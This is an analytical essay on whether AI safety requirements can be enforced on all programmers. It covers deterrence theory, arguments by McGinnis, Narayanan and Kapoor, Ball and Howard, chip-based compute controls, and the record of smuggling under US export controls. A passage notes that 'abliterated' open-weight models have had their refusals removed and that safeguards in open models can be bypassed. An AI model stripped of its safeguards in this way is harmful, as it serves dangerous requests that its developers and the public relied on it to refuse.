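# Low barriers to entry in software and the enforceability of universal AI safety requirements

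## What the rules would cover and what enforcing them means

A safety requirement on AI code is a legal rule about how people may write, train, release or run the software behind an artificial intelligence system. Software has low barriers to entry, meaning that a newcomer needs little money, equipment, skill, materials or permission to start. An aircraft maker needs a factory, which an inspector can find, whereas a programmer needs little more than a computer and can work in a bedroom without anyone knowing. Some writers conclude that no government could ever enforce a safety requirement on everyone who writes AI code. Others reply that the most capable AI requires far more than a computer, or that a rule can be effective without reaching every programmer.

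Whether rules can be enforced against private programmers affects how any AI law should be designed. If enforcement is hopeless, a rule that covers these programmers slows down those who obey it and gives a head start to those who don't. *Regulation and AI Risk*, by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, traces this worry to Kaushal and Nolan (2015). If enforcement works only on some people, legislators have to decide early whom the law should address. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a guide for lawmakers, also notes that measures which decentralise AI development may make enforcement harder. Legislators are making these decisions now. In early December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

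### The parts of an AI system

Code, the human-readable instructions of a program, is only one part of an AI system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists three technical inputs: data, algorithms (which programmers write as code) and compute. Compute is the computing power that trains or runs a model, and it comes mostly from specialised AI chips. Skilled people combine the three inputs.

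Programmers of ordinary software spell out what the program should do, but for most current AI they write code for an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and for a procedure that adjusts those numbers. Chips then run that procedure over a large amount of text, images or other data. In a language model, roughly, the procedure compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run or alter the model without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues note that later "enhancement" of a model typically takes much less compute than the original training. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.

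Code, data and weights spread more easily than chips because they are files, which can be copied at almost no cost without removing the original. A chip is a physical object that officials can count and only one owner can hold at a time.

Developers also differ in whether they release their models' weights. Some keep the weights on their own servers and answer customers' requests from there (closed models), while others publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight models). Open-source models are ones whose code is published, and some models are both open-weight and open-source. Releasing the weights matters for enforcement because the developer then has much less chance of seeing what people do with the model on their own machines. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that keeping its Claude models closed helped Anthropic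 discover that people were misusing them in ways that could support biological weapons development, and that the company banned the accounts.

### Where a rule could apply

A rule could apply at any of six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who does it | What a rule might demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | A programmer writes code that defines, trains or runs a model | Anyone with a computer | No work on a forbidden kind of program |
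| Training | Chips run the code over data and produce weights | Whoever has enough compute | Notice to a regulator before a large run |
| Publishing | The developer puts code or weights online, or opens a service | The developer | Safety tests first |
| Hosting | A company stores models for download or rents out machines | Model-sharing sites, cloud companies | Removal of a dangerous model |
| Running | Someone loads the weights onto hardware and sends the model requests | The developer, a cloud customer, a person at home | A safeguard that stays switched on |
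| Using | Someone acts on the output | Anyone | No use for fraud or weapons |

Writing software leaves almost no outward trace, and neither does running a small model at home. Publishing does leave one, because people must be able to find a file for it to be public. How visible training is depends on its size. A large run often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, while a small one takes a desktop machine.

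Testing before release is perhaps the most familiar kind of safety requirement, and two of the proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe include versions of it. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a release. A company that publicly released a model without the required testing or approval would reveal the violation by releasing it.

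A built-in safeguard is harder to enforce, because it has to stay in place after other people have the software. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) imagined a law requiring browser manufacturers to add a "kids mode", which would signal to websites that the user was a minor and oblige them to block adult material. Lessig thought this workable because two companies, one of them Netscape, produced 90 per cent of browsers and could not hide from regulators. *The Limits in Open Code* (Lessig, 1999) described a contrary case. The French government had asked Netscape to alter an encryption standard so that the authorities could read the traffic. Netscape had by then opened its source code, and reportedly answered that it could do very little, since users who disliked the French version could swap in another. Lessig concluded that a government's power over code depends partly on who controls the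 code. Open-weight models look much like the Netscape case. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, one that no longer refuses requests, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under that word.

The remaining example is a ban on a class of research. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight. Hashim reads this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Violations would happen at the writing and training stages, before there is any product to inspect. Staff at a large company may report a violation, but a lone researcher has no colleagues to do so.

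### Universal scope and universal compliance

A rule has universal scope if it legally applies to everyone who writes or runs AI code. It has universal compliance if nobody breaks it. A legislature can give a rule universal scope just by how it words the law, but it is hard to think of an important law that has achieved universal compliance.

Whether an AI rule binds everyone is a separate question from how much harm a few violations would do. The law against murder binds everyone in the country, and nobody calls it unenforceable just because some people commit murder anyway. Tax law covers everyone with taxable income, and some of them cheat. The tax system exists to raise revenue, so it can serve its purpose fairly well while a minority evades it. Each murder, by contrast, is a complete failure of the rule for the victim, but the law is still worth having because there would be more murders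 without it.

A rule can also achieve full compliance without being universal. California's law on frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at a given time) covers only developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Every firm under the law could comply while any number of smaller programmers continued to work outside its scope.

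How much compliance a rule needs depends on its goal. Kerr's *Enforcing Law Online* (2007) contrasts copyright, which works if rights holders sell enough copies to keep creating, with China's internet censorship, which fails if millions of people can get around it. An AI rule could resemble either case.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

People who say universal enforcement is impossible may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

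They may mean that it is technically impossible because no method exists at any budget. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues complain in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that lawyers sometimes propose such rules. A law requiring every open-weight model to carry a safeguard that no user could remove may be an example. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards in such models "can be bypassed". If that is true of every known technique, even a willing developer could not comply. Claims of technical impossibility can become outdated. In the 1990s many people thought the internet was by nature impossible to regulate. Lessig answered that it had no fixed nature and that governments could push companies to change its design.

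They may mean that it is impossible at an acceptable price. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, observed that with enough police a state could identify almost every speeding car. It chooses not to because enforcement is costly, and spending comes near the level that would catch nearly everyone only for crimes of enormous importance. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, show that where the penalty is a fine, the best policy leaves some harmful acts undeterred. If the expected fine equals the harm, the people it only just deters would have gained about as much as others would have lost, so society loses almost nothing by letting them go ahead and saves the cost of stopping them.

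The burden of enforcement is not only financial. Officials could in principle search every home computer in a country, but most citizens would find that intolerable. The newsletter From the New World calls the licensing of AI "completely infeasible" because it would mean sending bureaucrats into every company to supervise downloads, formulas and emails. This is an argument that enforcement would be too burdensome, not that it would be impossible, and it would be much weaker against a scheme that supervised ten companies.

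Or they may mean that enforcement can never be complete, because someone will always break the rule. This is almost certainly true of AI rules, as it is of laws against murder and tax evasion. The argument that some programmers will always escape enforcement establishes only this point and leaves the other two questions open.

### From violation to penalty

Enforcing a rule by punishment requires someone to notice the violation, work out who committed it, bring that person within reach of a court, and then impose a penalty.

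Private coding hinders enforcement most by making violations hard to notice. Polinsky and Shavell say the state can leave enforcement largely to private lawsuits when victims know who injured them, as they usually do when a contract is broken, but needs its own investigators when they don't. Breaking a safety requirement often has no victim at the time. Polinsky and Shavell distinguish penalties for a dangerous act, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, from penalties for the resulting harm, such as a spill. The penalty for the act can be smaller because most substandard tanks never leak, which helps when the offender could not pay for a disaster. But penalizing the act requires the authorities to inspect the tanks, and they have no routine way to inspect code on a private laptop.

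A state may be unable to identify a developer who publishes under a false name. Even if it knows who the developer is, it can normally act only against people or assets on its own territory, or where another state will enforce its judgment or extradite the suspect. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries. Kerr gives the example of Onel de Guzman, who sent out the "Love Bug" virus from the Philippines in 2000, causing billions of dollars in damage. Prosecutors never charged him, because the Philippines had no computer crime law that allowed extradition.

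The alternative to punishment is prevention, which means making the violation impossible to commit. Lessig compared this to a brick wall, which stops people as they try to pass and needs no penalty afterwards. Prevention can bypass most of the four steps. If a would-be violator cannot obtain the chips or the files, officials don't need to identify that person.

### The deterrence model

Punishment works mostly on people who never receive it, by changing what they expect. The standard model comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, though Polinsky and Shavell trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. In its simplest form, a person breaks a rule when

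gain > chance of punishment × penalty.

The chance of punishment depends on every step above. If officials notice half of all violations, identify the culprit in half of those cases, and reach and convict two fifths of the culprits they identify, the overall chance is 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/5, or one in ten. With a fine of $1,000, the expected penalty is then $100, which is Stigler's example. That would deter someone who stands to gain $50 from a violation, but not someone who stands to gain $150.

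If the activity moves to a private computer, where officials notice one violation in a thousand, and the later steps stay the same, the chance of punishment falls to one in 5,000 and the expected penalty to 20 cents. To restore the old $100, the legislature would have to raise the fine to $500,000, which many people could never pay. Prison can punish people who can't pay, but the model overstates how well severe penalties deter in general. It treats doubling the penalty as equivalent to doubling the chance of capture, whereas the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of research for US policymakers, calls the certainty of being caught a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. A rule therefore deters less than the model suggests when officials can seldom detect violations, however harsh the sentence.

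Mistakes weaken deterrence further. Wrongful acquittals lower the expected penalty for breaking a rule, and wrongful convictions raise the expected penalty for obeying it. Polinsky and Shavell show that both errors therefore reduce the incentive to obey. An inspector who cannot tell a forbidden program from a permitted one will make both. The model also explains little about people who want to do harm and don't much care what happens to them. Kerr makes the related point that online law can generally regulate businesses more easily than individuals, and the general public more easily than a few dedicated wrongdoers.

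### Three positions

The three positions below differ mainly on which people and which stages matter. The first is that writing code needs nothing scarce, so the chance of catching a private programmer is too low for any universal rule to work. McGinnis, cited by Kaj_Sotala and colleagues, argued in 2010 that research on human-level AI could be done in a garage, while nuclear weapons need substantial infrastructure. The second position is that the AI that most needs control also requires large quantities of chips or knowledge that few people have, and that governments can control both. The third is that the law can prevent most of the harm by binding the companies that build and host AI and the people who use it, while leaving the solitary programmer mostly alone.

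## The case that enforcement is impossible

The argument that nobody can enforce a safety requirement on all AI code fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI is software.
2. Anyone with a computer can write software alone, cheaply and unseen.
3. Software copies at almost no cost, so a program that one person has finished can soon be everywhere.
4. A universal requirement fails if anyone can ignore it.
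5. Therefore no government can enforce a universal safety requirement on AI.

Premises 2 and 3 are facts about code that hardly anyone disputes. Premise 1 is a claim about AI. It is true in the sense that a model consists of files, but the argument depends on a stronger claim, that anyone who can write and copy files has all they need to make a dangerous AI system. Training also takes chips. If a dangerous model needs thousands of them, one person working at home can write the code but can't train the model.

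Premise 4 is about rules in general, and it is false for most of them, including the laws against murder and tax evasion. It could still be true for AI rules if a single violation did enough harm.

### A ban on research

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made an early version of the case in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He was answering Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 had proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should abandon technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis argued that relinquishment would need specific legal prohibitions, and that these were "certain to be ineffective".

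McGinnis argued that if the United States gave up AI alone, hostile states would have more reason to develop it. A treaty would have to bind those states too, and Iran and North Korea had shown how hard it is to persuade a government to give up nuclear weapons. Verifying an AI treaty would be harder still. A nuclear bomb depends on relatively few technologies, whereas there are many possible routes to human-level AI, and researchers will probably find more. A bomb also takes infrastructure that hardly anyone but a state can afford, while AI research "can be done in a garage". For the same reason, McGinnis thought a country would struggle to enforce a research ban even on its own residents, who could make a lot of money from breaking it.

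Joy had suggested that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous AI research. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse and many governments to stop their scientists from keeping the oath. Even a willing scientist would have trouble complying, because nobody can predict which discoveries will move AI forward. This last problem would remain even if inspectors could read every laptop in the world.

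The garage comparison is weaker than it looks, because it compares doing research on AI with building a bomb. A physicist can do research on nuclear weapons with pencil and paper, and needs enriched uranium only to build one. The fair comparison is with building a powerful AI system, which also has a hardware requirement. McGinnis said that human-level AI requires computers with the capacity of a human brain, and expected them between 2025 and 2030 if chips kept improving at their historical rate. The garage claim was therefore partly a forecast that enough computing power would become cheap. McGinnis also limited the point about domestic enforcement to "current levels of technology". Colleges could do leading AI research in 2010, whereas a few large companies now train the most capable models.

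### Secret state programmes

In *Singularity Rising* (2012), the economist James Miller applied the argument to governments developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises his case. Miller argued that every nation would benefit from avoiding an AGI arms race, which he thought could even end in a nuclear first strike by the losing country. But he also argued that a secret programme would be so easy to hide that most nations might break a treaty anyway.

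In the deterrence model, the chance of punishment is close to zero, so no penalty is large enough to outweigh the gain. A state that suspects its rivals of cheating has a further reason to cheat, because it risks coming second if it keeps the treaty. Miller saw the same pattern among companies, which take risks because a competitor might take them first.

Miller's argument doesn't depend on people being able to build AI in a garage. A government can buy thousands of chips and order its staff to keep quiet, so the argument would hold even if AI turned out to be very expensive, as long as the programme stayed hidden. For the same reason, it has little bearing on private programmers.

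Arnold (2025) raises a modern version of Miller's worry in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Arnold criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a plan under which states would deter one another from racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by threatening to disable each other's projects. The plan works only if states can see how far their rivals have got, which Arnold argues is harder than its proponents admit.

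One reply is that leaders who thought building superintelligence was suicide would have little reason to do it, however well they could hide it. According to *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, people who expect states to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. The reply seems right, but it depends on governments sharing a belief that many of them don't seem to hold.

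Sotala and Yampolskiy question whether AGI could be developed in secret. They note that cutting-edge research tends to need major investments, which fairly modest surveillance might detect, though they acknowledge that several writers think AGI would be much easier to develop unnoticed than nuclear weapons. They also cite researcher Carl Shulman's suggestion that AI could help verify treaties. A machine inspector could have full access to a country's secrets if its builders made it unable to report anything except violations.

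The survey's 2015 suggestion that AGI might require a large, detectable investment was a single hedged sentence with no figures. The most capable models have since become much more expensive, which supports it. But the survey also describes how it could be wrong. A conceptual breakthrough might let AGI run on far less hardware, or the software might arrive late, when powerful computers were already cheap and common. In either case there might be no large investment to detect.

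Sotala and Yampolskiy also accept something close to premise 4. They write that a solution has to make most AGIs safe, or perhaps nearly all of them. They also say that nobody has found a clear line between ordinary AI and AGI, and that developers who consider the rules a nuisance may follow only the letter of them. They are still "generally supportive of regulation", because states have brought many other technologies under international rules and because an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes, but they say they don't know which kind of regulation would work best.

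### Licences that expire

By 2023 the leading proposal was to require a licence for training the largest models, and the objection changed accordingly. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that a licence does little by itself because malicious actors can train a model without one. The government would therefore have to monitor data centres for customers who use a lot of computing power. That can work while training is expensive, but better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability, so the government would have to monitor ever smaller customers until there were too many to police. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought it would gain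 "at most" a few years.

Their example was Falcon, then one of the best open models, which was trained on 384 Nvidia chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the cloud prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million. They settle on less than $1 million, noting that bulk buyers generally pay less. Many companies could afford this, but it falls well short of establishing premise 2, because anyone who rents 384 chips for two months has a supplier, an invoice and probably a contract.

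They argue that enforcement is possible at first but becomes too costly and intrusive as training gets cheaper. This is the second of the three meanings of "impossible". How much it matters depends on what people do in the years when enforcement is still possible.

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposes "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including licences, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. They argue that such policies would be brittle even if governments could enforce them. When a few companies supply everyone, thousands of applications share the same weaknesses, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because most computers ran Microsoft Windows. A leak of one company's weights could also undo the policy overnight.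 But they concede that nonproliferation looks appealing, and possibly even necessary, to someone who expects superintelligence. Their opposition therefore rests partly on a forecast that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

They returned to the subject in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Controls on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable, they write, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and that requirement is hard to get around. They see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they now estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones.

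The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a collapse from years to months. The 2023 figure is the time it takes for training a given model to become cheap enough for many people. The 2026 figure is how far the models anyone can download or rent lag behind the best ones. That lag is short largely because well-funded companies openly publish their weights or sell access to their models. Governments now permit this but could order the companies in their territory to stop, so the short lag is weak evidence about what governments could prevent.

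According to Kapoor and Narayanan, prevention would require governments to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable closed ones, and to have continuing authority over which models companies could release. Their objection at this point is to the loss of liberty. They fear that demands for such powers would grow with each new generation of AI, and then with each later digital technology.

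### Reaching every computer

Two other writers considered what it would take to enforce a rule on everyone. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, addressed the fear that AI would help small groups make biological weapons. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional in early 2024, Ball called software "a manifestation of thought". On this view, software is a form of knowledge, so governments can't easily stop it from spreading. Legitimate businesses will mostly follow safety standards, but a fine is unlikely to deter somebody planning a biological attack. The government would have to prevent that person from getting the ingredients of AI.

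Ball then noted that biological data, model designs and training software are all freely available. One public dataset contains genetic data from 2,504 people. One published model, CodonBERT, designs sequences of mRNA (the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins), and Ball estimated that training it would cost about $1,000 on rented machines. To deny all this to an attacker, the government would have to remove it from the internet. It would also have to remove open models that met its safety standards, because the attacker could modify them. Ball concluded that this would take something like China's Great Firewall, which censors the Chinese internet.

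But Ball listed three ingredients of a model (data, software and compute) and deliberately left compute for later. The exercise therefore shows that data and code are hard to withhold, which few people would deny, and leaves open whether chips are. CodonBERT shows that some useful models are very cheap, but it doesn't establish that such a cheap model could be very dangerous. Ball doubted that any AI model could enable an untrained person to make new biological weapons.

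Ball's description of software as thought has a legal counterpart. TRAILS's *Why Regulating AI Will be Difficult — or Even Impossible*, first published in the Washington Examiner, reports the view that AI is "merely code" and that the US Constitution protects code as speech. This obstacle is separate from the one in the five-step argument, because courts can strike down a rule that police could easily enforce.

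Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, went further than Ball and did consider compute. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can build a general-purpose model that is impossible to misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. The only way to guarantee safety is therefore to keep the public away from the model itself and offer a restricted service instead. But the weights are only numbers, and people who want the full model will steal it, bribe an employee for it, or train their own for perhaps $100 million, which many large companies and most governments could afford.

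Howard argued that limits on compute would also fail because volunteers can connect their home computers over the internet and train a model together. In 2023, by his account, the world had more computing capacity in gaming machines than in AI. People had already lent their computers to science through projects such as Folding@home and SETI@home. The policy researcher Yo Shavit, who studied how chips could help governments monitor training, had called policing people's personal computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", but Howard answered that no lesser measure would work.

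This is the most complete version of the case, and its weakest part is probably the argument about volunteers. Howard concedes that a campaign on that scale would be difficult to organise. It would also be public, since nobody can recruit a vast number of gamers in secret. A government might still fail to stop it, especially if the volunteers lived in many countries. The argument about theft is stronger, because a thief gets the finished model without needing any of the chips that trained it.

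### What they would do instead

These writers all still want governments to act. McGinnis wanted them to fund "friendly AI", meaning AI that will not use its autonomy to endanger people. Panels of scientists would choose the projects, as the US National Institutes of Health does for medical research, and the programme would start small. McGinnis preferred grants to a prize because officials couldn't define a finished friendly AI. If the funded projects stayed ahead, their systems could help find ways to contain more dangerous ones. Kaj_Sotala and colleagues report that Kaushal and Nolan, who worried that rules would give violators a head start, also proposed public money, possibly for an "AI Manhattan Project". Governments can give grants without having to catch secret programmers, but the grants don't stop those programmers, and McGinnis admitted that success was not guaranteed.

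Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They point to computer security, where worms began causing billions of dollars in damage. The main response was to improve browsers and operating systems, test software automatically, fix flaws faster and pay people who reported them, and nobody restricted access to computers. For biological threats, they suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. More controversially, they favour spreading access to AI through open model releases, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

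The AI policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI will spread. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner complains that many opponents of nonproliferation stop there, as if proving that a policy won't work also removed the danger. Toner proposes using "adaptation buffers", the periods between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability, to build defences. Delay is then useful even if everyone has the ability in the end, because a rule that slows its spread by a year gives defenders an extra year. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept a mild form of this argument, saying that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

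Ball and Howard prefer to regulate physical materials and the uses of AI. In 2024 Ball suggested that the US medical regulator could require AI in medical devices to meet minimum standards, and that government agencies could refuse to buy models that fell short. Ball compared this to schools choosing which biology textbooks to teach from, even though anyone may publish one. Ball also wanted export rules for DNA synthesis machines, mandatory screening of DNA orders, and identity checks on the customers of data centres and remotely operated laboratories, to guard against biological weapons. The data centre checks are a control on compute, so Ball's proposals include part of the rival position.

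Howard would hold people liable for the harm they do with AI and require them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. Howard wrote that securing every benchtop DNA printer would be a big job, but a smaller and less invasive one than restricting every computer. This approach relies on Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In practice, the line between development and use is hard to draw. A company that lets a new model write code or browse the web in internal tests is already using it, so a rule about use would have to apply inside the company.

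Ball's recommendations have changed since then. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Such laws would regulate development, but only by a handful of firms. By July 2026 Ball was head of strategic futures at OpenAI and was calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), on the ground that they discourage investment in frontier models. This economic objection doesn't bear on whether rules can be enforced. Howard has stayed closer to the original position. In a thread that Willison (2026) quoted in June, Howard opposed slowing down self-improving AI and wanted to "democratize it as much as possible".

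### From "some will evade" to "the rule is useless"

Most versions of the argument move too fast from premise 4 to the conclusion. Some people will evade any rule on AI, but that makes the rule useless only if they can do about as much harm with it in place as without it. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that malicious actors "can simply ignore" a licence, and Howard calls the attempt to control AI pointless. Neither observation shows how much harm the evaders could still do.

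Ball comes closest to filling the gap. With biological weapons, the few people it is most important to stop are also the least likely to obey a rule. Unlike a tax law, such a rule can fail even if most people comply.

But even groups determined to evade the rules depend on companies that follow them. Hardly any terrorist group could train a capable model, so a group that wanted one would probably download a company's. If companies test their models and hold back the dangerous ones, the group has to start with a worse model. A rule can also make a published model harder to get. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people who wanted an outlawed model would need a site such as Hugging Face to download it, or servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and that a US ban can reach all of these. Outlawed models would go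 underground, where most ordinary users wouldn't look for them. This argument is convincing for casual users and for models too large to run at home. It is less convincing for a determined group with a private copy and its own hardware, and the article itself says that the real enforcement problem lies with facilities and companies outside US jurisdiction.

Whether "some will evade" makes a rule useless therefore depends on several facts. One is how much it costs to build a seriously dangerous model, and how quickly that cost is falling. If it costs a few thousand dollars, McGinnis was right about the garage. Another is whether a company or a state can hide a large training run, which determines how much of Miller's argument holds. It also matters how many people can still obtain a model after its weights leak or a government bans it, and whether defences such as DNA screening improve faster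 than the abilities they guard against.

Finally, the argument depends on how much damage one violator can do. Suppose that 1,000 groups would build a dangerous system without a rule, and that a rule stops 990 of them. If each group would do a similar, limited amount of harm, the rule prevents 99 per cent of the harm. But if any one of these systems could kill everyone, as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky have feared a superintelligence could, stopping 990 groups is not enough.

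## The case for enforcing through chips and research controls

A government that can't watch every programmer may still be able to control the machines that programmers need. The code for training a large model may be free, but the training takes thousands of specialised chips. These chips may therefore be a chokepoint, meaning an input so scarce and necessary that controlling it gives control of most of the activity.

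### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute has four properties that make it a better target for regulators than data, algorithms or finished models.

AI chips are detectable when many of them are in one place. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and they think the search may become quite difficult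 below 100.

Compute is also excludable, meaning a supplier can withhold it from a particular buyer, which is hard to do with files. It is quantifiable too, because officials can count the chips and multiply by their speed. The research group Epoch AI, for example, estimated that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

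Finally, a few companies dominate AI chip production. In 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC made about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, built all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and two or three firms dominated production of the fast memory that AI chips use. A country that wanted to escape controls would have to reproduce most of this supply chain. China is trying to, and already makes some notable AI chips.

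The argument applies only to large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from the rules, partly to protect people's privacy. They admit that some specialised models, such as those for military use, could be dangerous without much compute, and that other measures would have to deal with them. The argument therefore works only to the extent that dangerous models require large amounts of compute.

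### From the factory to the penalty

No country runs a full system of this kind, but the proposals are detailed enough to show how one would work. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, monitors would record each new AI chip at the factory and track it through packaging, testing and sale. Any plant they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that chip sellers apply for a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt, but they would still have to report every resale or move.

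Under the draft agreement, governments also keep a register of large chip clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. They update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before chips move. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, so that owners can't report working chips as broken and secretly sell them.

A developer planning a large training run reports it beforehand and hands over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors then check that the chips are doing what the developer declared. They can install cameras, measure power use, or rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. They can also limit what the chips can do. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with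 slow cables can run models for customers but can't easily train a large one.

The penalties for cheating include fines, prosecution and a ban on buying more chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would also use chips that need regular digital permission to keep running, so that they could be disabled much like a stolen iPhone. That technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues expected a secure version to take two to five years to develop, and would keep inspectors in the buildings until then.

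A register makes punishment easier because it already records who owns each large cluster. The main problem left for officials is finding undeclared clusters.

### The record of export controls

The US effort to keep advanced AI chips out of China is the nearest thing to a test of enforcement through chips. Its purpose is to preserve an American lead, not to make AI safer, but it shows how well a government can keep chips from buyers who badly want them. The controls began in October 2022. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* recounts that a year later the government extended them to chips that companies had designed to fall just below the original limits.

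Smugglers have moved many chips into China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in China and 3 per cent of the world's. This is the median from combining two estimates, one of 530,000 based on shipments that prosecutors and journalists say were diverted, and one of 700,000 based on the number of dealers in China and the volumes they handle. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

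The smugglers use ordinary trade fraud methods. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* describes a network centered on a Houston company that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The company's owner pleaded guilty. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The monitoring group C4ADS, whose findings appear in Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, traced chips through Chinese universities, other Asian countries and, most of all, shell companies.

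Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push* covers a congressional hearing in February 2026 at which Congresswoman Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that only 11 officers were checking abroad how buyers used controlled goods. David Peters, the head of export enforcement, suggested that penalties might start at four times the value of the illegal sale. In the deterrence model, if one deal in four led to such a fine, the expected penalty would equal the value of the deal, which should exceed the profit. Epoch AI's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. But a detected case may not lead to a fine, so the chance of punishment is probably lower, and the fine would have to be larger to have the same effect.

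Chinese companies could also get around the controls legally by renting chips abroad. The investor Stephen Wu, quoted in Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls*, explained that the rules restrict where a chip goes, not who uses it, so a customer in Shenzhen could log in to a fully compliant data centre in Malaysia. The Biden administration wrote a worldwide licence requirement in January 2025, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it and replaced it only in November 2026. The new rule requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and restricts sales to foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese firms.

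The US government itself licensed the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters. That is about twice as many as smugglers delivered in the previous two years, which Epoch AI estimates at 466,000, though some of the licensed chips may not have shipped. China's supply of American chips is therefore partly a result of US policy, so it is a poor guide to what a determined government could prevent.

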